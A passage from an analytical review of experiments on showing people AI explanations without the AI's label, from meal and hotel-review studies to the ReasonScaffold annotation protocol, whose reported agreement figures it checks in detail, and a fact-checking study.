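and the change is 0 if they are equal. Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has made half the possible improvement and scores .5, while someone who drops from 50% to 25% scores −.5. The immediate gain compares the question with help or feedback to the first question, and learning compares the last question to the first. Each person had fewer than three facts per condition on average, so individual scores were coarse and the results depend on averages over a few hundred people.

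| AI help | Measure | With AI help | Feedback: right or wrong | Feedback with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | Immediate gain | .341 | .167 | .158 |
| | Learning | .206 | .189 | .325 |
| Own answer first | Immediate gain | .391 | .110 | .178 |
| | Learning | .121 | .157 | .354 |
| Explanation only | Immediate gain | .422 | .158 | .144 |
| | Learning | .342 | .138 | .320 |

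All three kinds of AI help immediately improved people's choices. But people who saw a recommendation with its explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. The same explanations taught people a good deal when given as feedback, so the explanations themselves were not at fault. People who also saw a recommendation apparently did not absorb them.

Participants who answered before seeing the recommendation improved their answers afterwards, but they did not learn more than they did from right-or-wrong feedback. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that they may have accepted or rejected the recommended answer without combining the explanation with what they knew.

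Only the explanation on its own produced both benefits. People learned about as much from it as from feedback with an explanation. The researchers repeated this experiment with new volunteers, and every significant difference held, with effects of similar size. (The paper gives the size of this replication as 270 in some places and 300 in others; its breakdown by gender adds up to 300.)

No experiment directly compared showing an explanation alone with showing a recommendation and an explanation. The learning scores of .342 and .206 come from different groups, with mostly unpaid volunteers in the recommendation experiment and mostly paid crowdworkers in the explanation-only experiment. This is unlikely to have caused the difference in scores, because the replication used only volunteers. The screens also differed. Green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone, and to the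 recommended answer in the other AI conditions. Gajos and Mamykina doubt that this mattered much, because people learned from explanations given as feedback without any such emphasis.

The benefit also varied between people. In the explanation-only experiment and its replication, participants answered four questions about how much they enjoy demanding thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. With the explanation alone, the half who enjoyed such thinking more had a learning score of .388, against .255 for the rest. The two halves did not differ significantly with either kind of feedback. This is consistent with the method working through effort, so hiding labels may help much less with annotators who would prefer not to make that effort.

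### An assistant that was never wrong

The instructions described the Meal Assistant as "right most of the time but not always", but it was always right. The experiments could not measure overreliance because there was no wrong advice to follow. Gajos and Mamykina acknowledge this and leave open whether withholding the recommendation reduces overreliance.

Supporters' argument depends on annotators checking the reasoning against the item. Participants in the meal experiments, however, could do well just by working out which answer the explanation supported. Someone asked to find the fattier meal, who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat, can pick the one with avocado. That person gets the question right and remembers the fact for later, so both scores go up. If the explanation had been false, the same person would have chosen the wrong meal and learned something untrue.

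The Meal Assistant also gave a different kind of help from what annotators of subjective text would see, because it supplied facts that many participants lacked. A model's reasoning about the train sentence offers an interpretation but no new facts, since the annotator already knows what "at least" means. Remembering that interpretation is an improvement only if it is a good one.

Participants also chose between only two meals, so a sentence about one of them was enough to separate them. Gajos and Mamykina note that with many options, the explanation has to address the alternatives the person is considering, and that designers would need new methods to predict these. Annotators often have many options, and those in the study by Schroeder and colleagues chose from lists of 20 or 41 themes.

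### Spotting deceptive hotel reviews

Unlike the meal experiments, an earlier experiment used a fallible model and directly compared explanations with and without the model's answer. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowdworkers had written the fakes. The model, a simple program that weighs individual words, classified 87% of the test reviews correctly.

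Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each after three practice examples and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Some got an explanation without the program's answer, in one of three forms:

- **Highlighting:** the ten words that mattered most to the program, all in one colour.
- **Heatmap:** the same ten words, with darker shades for the more important ones.
- **Examples:** the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one.

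The colours did not show whether a word suggested a genuine or a fake review, because that would have revealed the answer. This makes the display closer to evidence than to written reasoning.

| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Program's answer | 61.9% |
| Program's answer and examples | 69.7% |
| Program's answer and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Program's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

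Explanations alone helped only slightly. The improvement over no help was statistically significant for highlighting and the heatmap, but not for examples. People who saw only the heatmap were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the program's answer, so their accuracy was between 51.1% (no help) and 61.9% (answer only). People who saw both the heatmap and the answer reached 72.5%, so hiding the answer lowered accuracy by about 11 to 21 percentage points.

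That is a large loss, but the task was unfavourable for explanations alone. Without help, people could barely do better than guessing, so they had little knowledge to check the explanations against. Some of what they knew came from the practice examples. One participant noticed that the fake example was full of "my" and "I" and looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Lai and Tan suspect that highlighting might not have helped without the practice reviews. Highlighting "my" in dark blue shows people that the word matters, but not whether it suggests a fake or genuine review.

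The results also show why presenting a label with an explanation is risky. In Lai and Tan's study, participants who saw the program's answer with ten words highlighted at random followed it significantly more often than those who saw the answer alone. Participants followed the program more often with a real heatmap (78.7% of the time) than with a random one (73.4%), so the content of the explanation mattered, but part of the effect came from just having an explanation.

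Lai and Tan describe the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and human agency, meaning how far the decision remains the person's own. The meal experiments seem to avoid this trade-off, because people who saw only an explanation chose well and also learned. The likely reason is that, although both studies hid the answer, it was much easier to work out in the meal experiments. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" almost gives the answer to a question about fat, whereas a highlighted "my" in Lai and Tan's study does not. For people who cannot do a task unaided, an explanation may help mainly to the extent that it lets them work out the answer.

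### Language models and hidden verdicts

Language models can write explanations that are fuller than a heatmap, but not necessarily more useful. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested explanations without a verdict for spotting AI-written text. They took Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT and had GPT-5.4 write a new version of each one from a summary. Three leading models, instructed not to give a verdict, then wrote hints for each text. Every hint began with "Look for", as in "Look for em dashes".

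With the hints, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions over four months and were right 51.3% of the time. They recognised 61.2% of the human texts but only 41.2% of the AI texts. Everyone saw hints, so it is unclear whether people would have done better or worse without them. A language model given the same texts and hints was right 76.4% of the time, which suggests that people lacked the background knowledge to use the hints. As with the highlighted words in hotel reviews, a hint to look for a feature is of little use to someone who does not know which answer the feature supports.

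Shu and colleagues then trained a model to write hints that lead people to correct decisions. They used the volunteers' decisions to build a simulator that estimates q, the probability that a person who sees a given text and hint will answer correctly. Each hint the model wrote received a reward of 1 + ln q, with a floor of −5. Compared with the reward at q = 50%, the reward was about 0.59 higher at 90% and about 1.61 lower at 10%, so it especially discouraged misleading hints.

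In a randomised experiment with 693 new participants, people who saw the hints trained on real human decisions were right 63.7% of the time, after adjustment for differences between people and texts. The figure was 55.1% for the best alternative, hints trained by the same method on simulated decisions, and 51.0% for hints trained to suit an AI judge's preferences.

It is less clear how the trained hints helped. Shu and colleagues point out that a hint's wording can imply a verdict. For one AI-written post about a new job, a hint about "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests a machine, while a hint about "informal emotive language" suggests a person, although both describe the same words. The training rewarded correct decisions however people reached them, so the model may have learned to point out more informative features or to convey its verdict more clearly through tone. Either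 would raise accuracy, but only the first fits the supporters' argument. The experiment also had no group that was shown the verdict directly, so it does not show how much hiding the verdict reduced accuracy.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) studied a task that needs no special knowledge. Crowdworkers rated how plausible an answer to an everyday question was, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the answer to rate was "bedroom". GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings from people who saw one or both arguments, and compared them with earlier ratings of the same answers from people who had seen neither.

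The arguments changed people's ratings even though they contained no new evidence about the situation, only possible circumstances, such as that people in many households share a bedroom. Arguments against correct answers lowered those answers' average rating by 1.39 points on one set of questions and 1.08 on the other. Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' average rating by nearly half a point on both sets. Arguments for correct answers slightly lowered their ratings, perhaps because defending something obvious makes it seem doubtful.

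GPT-4o argued for whichever side the researchers requested. People moved towards wrong answers when it argued for those answers, and away from correct answers when it argued against those. This happened even though they had no label to copy and the questions were about common sense, so they needed no expert help. The results count against the expectation that people will discount weak reasons once they have to judge for themselves, though arguments that openly take a side are a harsher test than balanced reasoning would be.

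Experts may not benefit from information alone either. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for teams treating severely injured children. Clinicians made better decisions than they did without AI when it both summarised information and recommended actions, but did not improve significantly when it only summarised information. Emergency care leaves little time to reason from a summary to a decision, so this result may apply more to work under time pressure than to annotation. But annotation often needs to be fast too, and explanations take time to read. In the hotel study, participants who had to compare examples took 14.4 minutes on average, while those who saw the program's answer and its stated accuracy took 8.3.

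A milder version of the idea shows the suggestion but withholds part of the explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Participants given partial explanations followed fewer wrong suggestions than those given none, and those given full explanations followed fewer still. Effort alone doesn't seem to explain this, since full explanations left people less to work out. A full explanation may simply make an error easier to see.

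People can also avoid the effort that a design is meant to require. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) studied learners who got hints instead of solutions and found that they tended to favour the hints that made the answer easiest to find over those that encouraged reflection. It concludes that withholding solutions is not enough. Annotators paid a fixed amount per item have a similar reason to skim a model's reasoning for the phrase that reveals its label.

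## The ReasonScaffold experiment

ReasonScaffold applies the idea of hiding the label to data annotation. When Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava tested it, annotators agreed with one another far more after reading a language model's reasoning, even though they changed only about 1% of their labels. Both results can be true only if a large majority of the texts belonged to one category. The experiment had no comparison group, so agreement could have risen because the reasoning was useful, because it drew annotators towards the model's judgement, or because they looked at each text a second time.

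### The protocol

The annotators labelled utterances from conversations. For the sentiment task, they chose between positive, negative and neutral. For the opinion task, they decided whether the speaker expressed a personal judgement, preference or stance. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava used conversations because speakers often hint at an evaluation while talking about something else. The protocol has four steps:

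1. Annotators label every utterance alone, using only the guidelines. Nobody tells them that a second pass will follow, so they have no reason to put off hard decisions.
2. The model writes its own examples of each category. These show where it draws the line between, say, a neutral utterance and a negative one.
3. In the same prompt, the model analyses the utterance step by step. It points out telling words and relevant context, and it discusses how neighbouring categories differ.
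4. Annotators return to their first labels and read the examples and the analysis, but not the model's label. They may change a label only if the explanation reveals a cue they had missed or clarifies an unclear boundary.

Suppose an annotator first labels "At least the train was only ten minutes late today" as neutral because it seems to report a delay. The annotator then reads in the model's analysis that "at least" compares today with worse days. Under the instruction, the annotator may change the label if they had overlooked those words, but should keep it if they had noticed them and still thought the sentence neutral.

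The examples in the second step could reveal the model's label. If the model's example of a negative utterance is a softened complaint about a late bus, an annotator can guess how the model would label the train sentence. The paper refers to an appendix for the prompts, but the appendix is missing, so it is hard to judge how often this could happen.

The two-pass structure comes from the Delphi method, in which experts give independent judgements, receive feedback from the group and then revise. Organisers often use Delphi to bring experts closer together, so a rise in agreement is expected. However, Delphi experts move towards positions that other experts hold, whereas agreement in ReasonScaffold can rise because all the annotators move towards the interpretation of the single model that gives them feedback.

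Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava called the protocol ReasonAlign when they first described it in March 2026, in *Evaluating Reasoning-Based Scaffolds for Human-AI Co-Annotation*. They now prefer "scaffold" because they want to support annotators' reasoning without making them align with the model.

### Results

Four annotators per task labelled 500 utterances. All had annotated before, spoke fluent English and were familiar with conversational language. They did not discuss the task or practise together beforehand, so that the first pass would show how much their readings naturally differed. The experiment measured agreement as the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators.

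| Task | Kappa, first pass | Kappa, second pass | Labels revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | .76 | .98 | 0.74% |
| Opinion | .73 | .85 | 1.05% |

The last column, the Annotator Effort Proxy, is the share of labels that annotators changed in the second pass. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava say that it measures how stable people's interpretations were, not effort or time, despite its name. They conclude that annotators kept most of their labels and resolved a small number of difficult cases in the same way. They advise caution about the .98 because the dataset was small.

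In the second pass, annotators have to reread every utterance and the model's reasoning about it, whether or not they change the label. At a revision rate of 0.74%, they reread about 135 utterances for each label they change. ReasonScaffold suggests that the pass adds only a modest amount of time because so few labels change, but the low rate doesn't show this. It could also mean that some annotators skimmed the reasoning, and the experiment did not record reading times.

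### Do the figures fit together?

A rise in kappa from .76 to .98 is very large for so few revisions. The paper does not examine whether they could produce it, but it reports enough figures to check.

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the share of utterances on which a pair of annotators disagrees:

disagreement = (1 − κ) × (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is again the agreement expected by chance. If it stays about the same between the two passes, then

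fall in disagreement = (κ after − κ before) × (1 − p_e)

Two annotators who disagree about an utterance can only come to agree if at least one changes their label. If each changes 0.74% of their labels, the share of utterances they disagree on can fall by at most 1.48 percentage points, twice the revision rate. The same limit applies to the average over all pairs in a group of four.

For sentiment, kappa rose by .22, so .22 × (1 − p_e) can be no more than .0148, and p_e, the chance agreement, must be at least about .93. Chance agreement is that high only when one category dominates, and here about 97% of labels would have to be in the same category. The same calculation for opinion gives a p_e of at least about .83, with about 90% of labels in the largest category.

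| | Sentiment | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in kappa | .22 | .12 |
| Largest possible fall in disagreement | 1.48 points | 2.10 points |
| Lowest possible chance agreement | about .93 | about .83 |
| Share of labels in the largest category | about 97% | about 90% |
| Revisions needed if categories were equally common | at least 7.3% | at least 3.0% |

Chance agreement can change a little when people revise labels. With so few revisions, even the largest possible change would make almost no difference to the share for sentiment and would lower the share for opinion only to about 89%.

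With 97% of labels in one category, the sentiment result looks much less dramatic. Pairs of annotators would have agreed on about 98.4% of utterances before reading the reasoning and 99.9% afterwards. In the simplest case that fits, one annotator disagreed with the other three on about 16 of the 500 utterances, and the dissenter then joined the majority on 15 of them. Utterances that split the group two against two would make the figures harder to reconcile. Resolving such a split takes two revisions and removes four pairwise disagreements, whereas two revisions by lone dissenters remove six.

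The paper does not report how many utterances were in each category. A share of 97% is possible, since most of what people say while booking a ticket or reporting a fault may well be neutral, but such data would be an odd choice for studying disagreement. The share is also far higher than any in the large collection of tweets described in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016). Annotators labelled 26% of the English tweets negative, 46% neutral and 29% positive. Even in the most lopsided of the 17 datasets, tweets about stocks, the largest category had only 68% of the labels. To produce the reported rise in kappa, annotators would need to revise at least 7% of their labels with the English proportions, or at least 5% with the stock-market proportions.

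The paper's calibration result is also evidence against such a lopsided dataset. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava asked the model for the probability of each label and compared these with the human consensus using the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. The model scored .09 for sentiment, which they describe as well calibrated. But if 97% of utterances were neutral, forecasting "97% neutral" every time would score about .07, better than the model. If the categories were equally common, forecasting equal probabilities every time would score about .67, and the model's .09 would be impressive. The Brier score is therefore easiest to believe if the categories were fairly balanced, but the kappas and revision rates require them to be very unbalanced.

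The counts are also unclear. Four annotators labelling 500 utterances would produce 2,000 labels per task. A revision rate of 1.05% would then be 21 labels, but 0.74% would be 14.8, which is possible only if some labels were missing or the total was different. The paper also refers in places to "the two annotators", although four took part. If the kappas describe a single pair while the revision rates cover all four people, that pair could have made all the revisions. The largest categories could then be as small as about 93% for sentiment and 77% for opinion.

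The results therefore have two possible explanations. One category may have dominated, in which case the rise from .76 to .98 depends on about 15 utterances and is weak evidence about more varied data. Otherwise, at least one of the reported figures is wrong or does not measure what it is described as measuring. A table of each annotator's labels before and after would show which explanation is correct.

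### The case against anchoring

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava argue that their annotators used the reasoning selectively and critically. They say that hiding the label removed the strongest source of anchoring. They also point out that annotators revised few labels, that the revisions went in both directions, and that kappa measures agreement between annotators, not with the model.

Some annotators changed negative labels to positive while others did the reverse, and changes between the two opinion labels also went both ways. According to the paper, anchoring would typically cause a drift in one direction. But this is true only when the anchor is the same for every item. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune pulled estimates up or down depending on where it stopped, and a model's reading also changes from one utterance to the next. Its reasoning might lead one annotator to change the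 train sentence from positive to negative, and another to change "I suppose the new seats are fine" from negative to positive. Both annotators would have moved towards the model, but the table of revisions would show one change in each direction.

A better test is to count how many revised labels matched the one the model rated most probable. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava were well placed to do this, because they had collected the model's label probabilities to check its reliability. If nearly all the revised labels matched, the model's reasoning had probably conveyed its answer. If many did not, annotators had probably used the reasoning to reconsider and reach their own conclusions. Changing to the model's label would not prove that annotators had anchored, since the model may have given them a good reason to change. But the count would at least show whether hiding the label had kept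 them from learning the model's answer.

The low revision rate is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most utterances were never in dispute, so there was little reason for anyone to change those labels. It is more informative to ask how much of the original disagreement disappeared. If chance agreement barely changes, this depends only on the two kappas:

share of disagreement removed = 1 − (1 − κ after) / (1 − κ before)

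For sentiment this is 1 − .02 / .24, or about 92%, and for opinion about 44%. These shares do not depend on how common each category was. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava write that a substantial portion of the disputed items reached agreement, but give no figure. They also say that the remaining disagreements were mostly about utterances with more than one plausible reading. Almost no disagreements remained on the sentiment task, although they had chosen it because people can reasonably disagree about it. This would be a loss for a project meant to record different readings.

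The instruction probably lowered the revision rate too. Annotators could change a label only for a new cue or a clearer boundary, so they would keep it when they were unsure. They may also have wanted to defend their first label. The revision rate of below 1.1% therefore reflects the rules of the second pass as well as the influence of the reasoning, and we can't tell from it how strongly the reasoning affected annotators on utterances they were unsure about.

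The model's reasoning can raise kappa even though kappa compares annotators only with one another, because they all read the same reasoning about each utterance. If one annotator has labelled the train sentence positive and another negative, and both then read an analysis that leans towards "complaint", the first may switch to negative and so agree with the second. Similarly, when Schroeder and colleagues showed people suggested labels, all five annotators chose GPT-4's labels far more often. Both good reasoning and anchoring would be expected to raise agreement, so higher agreement is not evidence against anchoring.

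The model's consistency doesn't help settle this either. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava ran it three times on 100 utterances and found an average correlation of .94 between the probabilities it gave, but a model can differ from people in the same way on every run. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had GPT-5 score 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Its scores correlated at about .98 between runs, but it tended to treat opinions quoted in news stories as the writer's own. It rated one such story 70 points more subjective than the annotators did on average. If annotators had read GPT-5's reasons for these scores, they would all have been pushed in the same direction, and repeating the runs would not have revealed the problem.

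Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava acknowledge most of these limits. They did not measure anchoring directly or whether the labels were correct, and they accept that hiding the label does not remove every form of influence. They write that the reasoning may have given annotators shared biases, and they recommend checking for this by comparing the revised labels with expert judgements. However, their claim that revisions in both directions count against anchoring goes further than the evidence.

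### What a second look does without help

Even a perfect record of the revisions would not show that the reasoning caused them. Every annotator saw the reasoning in the second pass, so the experiment can only compare each person's labels before and after seeing it. By then they had labelled 500 utterances and may have had a clearer idea of where one category ended and another began. The second pass also gave them a chance to correct mistakes.

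Annotators sometimes change their labels even without seeing a model's reasoning. Mozetič and colleagues had about 15% of their tweets labelled twice, either by the same annotator or by two different ones. When the same person labelled an English tweet twice, the two labels matched 78% of the time, so about 22% of labels changed. That is roughly thirty times the share that annotators revised in the ReasonScaffold sentiment task, which was 0.74%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the ReasonScaffold annotators were revising labels they had already given, not starting again. But if even a few of their first labels were slips, a second look could account for some of the revisions.

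It is less clear whether a second look also makes people agree more. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied 25 people, who were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. The annotators labelled dialogues in which one speaker tries to influence a teenager, choosing from 20 techniques of influence. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again from scratch, without model help. Agreement barely rose, from .319 to .327 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The annotators had become faster and more confident, and the experts now named slightly more techniques per dialogue while the others named slightly fewer.

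Gailit and colleagues found a large rise in agreement when two of their annotators rescored 250 of the Estonian texts after four months, again without help. The correlation between the two annotators' scores on these texts rose to .678 from a weak first-round value, which the paper gives as .237 in its text and .148 in its table. The annotators recognised some of the texts but did not remember the scores they had given.

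Much of this rise may be a statistical effect. The researchers had picked 220 of the 250 texts because one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Some of those gaps would have come from a careless or unusual score, which is unlikely to recur on the same text. Agreement on texts selected for disagreement therefore tends to rise when people score them again, a pattern called regression to the mean. ReasonScaffold's annotators reviewed all 500 utterances, so this problem does not affect its overall kappas. It does affect the paper's analysis of how many initially disputed utterances later reached agreement.

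Agreement can also rise more easily without any help when annotators revise existing labels than when they label again from scratch. In a fresh round, they correct some old slips but make new ones, so agreement may not change. When revising, they can correct the slips they notice and leave the other labels alone. Neither of these two studies tested whether revision without help raises agreement.

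The closest test is a labelling experiment that included a comparison group who reviewed their answers without help. In *An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction*, Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues (2018) asked 196 crowdworkers to identify birds in photographs, choosing from four similar species. After each answer, workers saw the photograph and their own choice again and could change it. Half of them also saw the answer of another worker, drawn from the top-scoring 20% of the group without this help. Accuracy rose in the second stage for workers who saw another person's answer, but not for those who only looked again.

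The result from Kobayashi and colleagues gives ReasonScaffold some support, since it suggests that a second look achieves little unless it brings new information. The support is limited because they measured accuracy, not agreement, and because telling similar birds apart depends on perception. A worker who cannot see the difference the first time may not see it the second time either, whereas someone rereading a sentence may well notice a "not" or an "at least" they had missed.

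In their second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues had workers match paintings to four artists, then showed them either the correct answer or a random one. Accuracy rose only with correct answers. Workers changed about a quarter of their answers on average, compared with about a tenth in the bird task, which was much easier. The researchers point out that some workers may have adopted whatever answer they saw. In that case, the gain would come from the quality of the answers shown, not from rethinking. The same doubt applies when annotators see reasoning that reveals its label.

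Help can also affect later items. In the bird experiment, workers who had seen good answers later did better than the other group in a final test without help. ReasonScaffold's annotators read hundreds of analyses, along with the model's own examples of each category, so they may have learned the model's category boundaries and applied them to later utterances. This would make their labels more alike even where the reasoning about a particular utterance had no effect.

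A second-look control group would be simple to add to ReasonScaffold. After the first pass, researchers would randomly assign annotators to review their labels either with or without the model's reasoning. Both groups would have the same amount of time and would change a label only if they noticed a missed cue or a clearer boundary. If kappa rose from .76 to .85 in the group without reasoning and to .98 in the group with it, the reasoning would account for about .13 of the .22 rise. The comparison would still not show whether annotators changed labels because the reasons were good or because they were drawn towards the model. Testing that would also require trustworthy correct labels and a group that sees the model's label.

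The choice of utterances would matter as much as the extra group. If annotators disagree on only about 16 of 500 utterances, a few chance revisions could decide the result. Researchers would need a sample with enough positive, negative and neutral utterances, and enough disagreement in the first pass, for the groups to differ by more than a handful of labels.

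## Showing evidence or opposing arguments

ReasonScaffold's annotators all read the same model's analysis of each utterance, so they were all exposed to any slant in it. Some researchers think a model should supply material for a judgement without making a one-sided case. It could show evidence, such as quotations from sources, or argue for every possible answer. In the largest fact-checking experiment on this idea, evidence helped people when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong, but the benefit disappeared once people had more practice. Opposing arguments protected people from some of the model's errors but also made its correct advice less useful. Both methods are harder to apply to sentiment or opinion, where annotators already have the text in front of them.

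### Evaluative AI

Most systems that explain their advice give an answer and then explain why it is correct, a pattern that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. The person considers several options, and the system offers evidence for and against each one without recommending any. An annotator who leans towards "positive" for the sentence about the late train could see evidence for that reading ("at least" suggests relief) and against it ("late" reports a fault).

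Showing annotators the model's reasoning without its label gives them no recommendation, but the reasoning may still cover only the case for that label.

Miller accepts that recommendations may be the best way to improve some decisions, including decisions made at scale. Labelling a large dataset could well be such a case, because annotators spend little time on each item and small delays add up over thousands of items.

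Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of evaluative AI on a measure called weight of evidence. In its usual form, this is

weight of evidence = ln [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that "late" is three times as common in negative sentences as in others, and that "at least" is half as common. "Late" then has a weight of ln 3 (about 1.1) for the hypothesis that the train sentence is negative, and "at least" has a weight of ln 0.5 (about −0.7). The annotator sees one cue on each side but can add the weights to get 0.4 in favour of "negative", so a display with numbers can still come close to showing a label.

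In experiments by Le and colleagues, people made more accurate decisions with this kind of evidence than with recommendations or an explanation alone. They also relied on the AI less, and underreliance was slightly higher than with recommendations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions, and its participants engaged only superficially with the evidence for and against. Annotators who are shown reasoning without a label may likewise not read it.

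*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing evaluative AI on computational argumentation, a set of formal methods for working out which claims to accept when arguments support and attack one another. It also suggests that several models, with different sources and styles of reasoning, could debate the options. It is a position paper and does not test the proposal on people.

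### Nine versions of a fact-checking assistant

The most detailed comparison of evidence, reasoning and verdicts is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. A typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, stated that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and the majority label was treated as correct.

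The assistant was a version of Gemini trained to check facts in five steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave verdicts on the claims and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

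The model labelled 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while crowdworkers without help averaged 75.1%. But the model was correct on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, while the majority vote of unaided crowdworkers was correct on 71.3% of them. A project that let the model label the easy sentences would send these 280 to people, so Jain and colleagues tested which kind of help worked best for labelling them.

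The study had ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people each. One group had no help. Eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and the last saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Everyone with help also read warnings that the help could be misleading.

In the table, "better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the group without help. Everyone who saw the selected evidence could also see the full search results.

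| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% (no clear change) |
| Evidence | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) | 73.3% (better) |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict (two groups, with and without confidence) | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
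| Verdict | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% (better) | Worse | 69.8% (no clear change) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse | No clear change |
| Two opposing cases | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% (no clear change) |

(A figure caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the group without help, but 67.3% fits the group's results on the two kinds of sentence.)

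Evidence was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Search results alone made no clear difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the model's choice of relevant quotations. People were therefore still relying on the model's judgement of what was relevant, even without a verdict.

Showing people both the model's reasoning and its verdicts gave the best results where the model was right and the worst where it was wrong. The group that saw both, without confidence scores, correctly labelled about 86% of the sentences the model got right and 69.8% of all 280. These figures imply an accuracy of about 45% where the model was wrong, compared with 61.5% for people without help. The gain and the loss almost cancelled out, so neither would have been visible in an overall average.

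The two groups that saw reasoning without verdicts are the closest match to annotators who see a model's reasoning instead of its label. When the model was right, they were significantly more accurate than people without help. When it was wrong, they were somewhat less accurate, but not statistically significantly so. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people without help or people who saw only evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding reasoning to evidence makes people less accurate, although the results for evidence alone were better.

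People shown a verdict without reasoning or a confidence score followed the same pattern as people shown reasoning without a verdict. They did clearly better where the model was right and not significantly worse where it was wrong. The clear losses came when people saw a verdict together with reasoning or a confidence score. This suggests that a project could limit overreliance by hiding either the verdict or the reasons that make it persuasive. However, with groups of about 70 people, a moderate loss could easily go undetected.

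The reasoning also favoured one label. In the paper's sample output, the reasoning includes the claim that several sources confirm that strawberries contain vitamin C, so annotators could probably still infer the label "Accurate" if it were removed.

### Limits of the result for evidence

The advantage of showing evidence alone depends partly on how often the model is right. With evidence alone, people correctly judged about 79.3% of the sentences that the model got right and 64.0% of those it got wrong. When they also saw the model's reasoning and verdicts, the figures were 86% and about 45%. Evidence alone therefore gives higher overall accuracy when the model is right less than about 74% of the time, assuming that people respond to each display in the same way on other items. Jain and colleagues found that some kinds of help beat evidence on sentences where the model was more confident.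 A project that shows the same help on every item, easy and hard, might therefore get more accurate labels by showing the verdict. It might do better still by accepting the model's labels on the easy items, for the reasons that apply to suggested labels generally.

The statistical support is also modest. The study compared each of nine kinds of help with no help, and the overall gain from evidence had a p-value of .023. A simple correction for nine comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about .006.

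The experiment did not isolate the harm from bad evidence. Jain and colleagues divided the sentences by whether the model's final verdict was right, but a model can find good quotations and draw the wrong conclusion from them. Someone who sees only those quotations may well reach the right answer. Evidence did no harm where the model was wrong, but the evidence for many of those items may have been sound, so misleading quotations could still mislead people.

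In a related test, participants still relied too much on the model when they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences that the model got wrong, the accuracy of people without help rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but those who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided people. With the bonus, showing evidence no longer improved overall accuracy significantly (72.4% against 68.9% without help).

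Practice changed the results more. Jain and colleagues later ran another wave with the same pool of crowdworkers, many of whom had done similar tasks since the first. Without help, they judged 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Showing them evidence made no significant difference. Showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. Evidence may have helped the less practised workers mainly by sparing them research that they later learned to do themselves.

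This matters for annotation because people often label hundreds or thousands of items. A display that helps on the first day may be useless a week later, and one that includes verdicts may start to do harm. The later wave did not cleanly isolate the effect of practice, since people could join more than one experiment and some had worked on other teams' tasks. Its results are still a reason to repeat a comparison during a long project.

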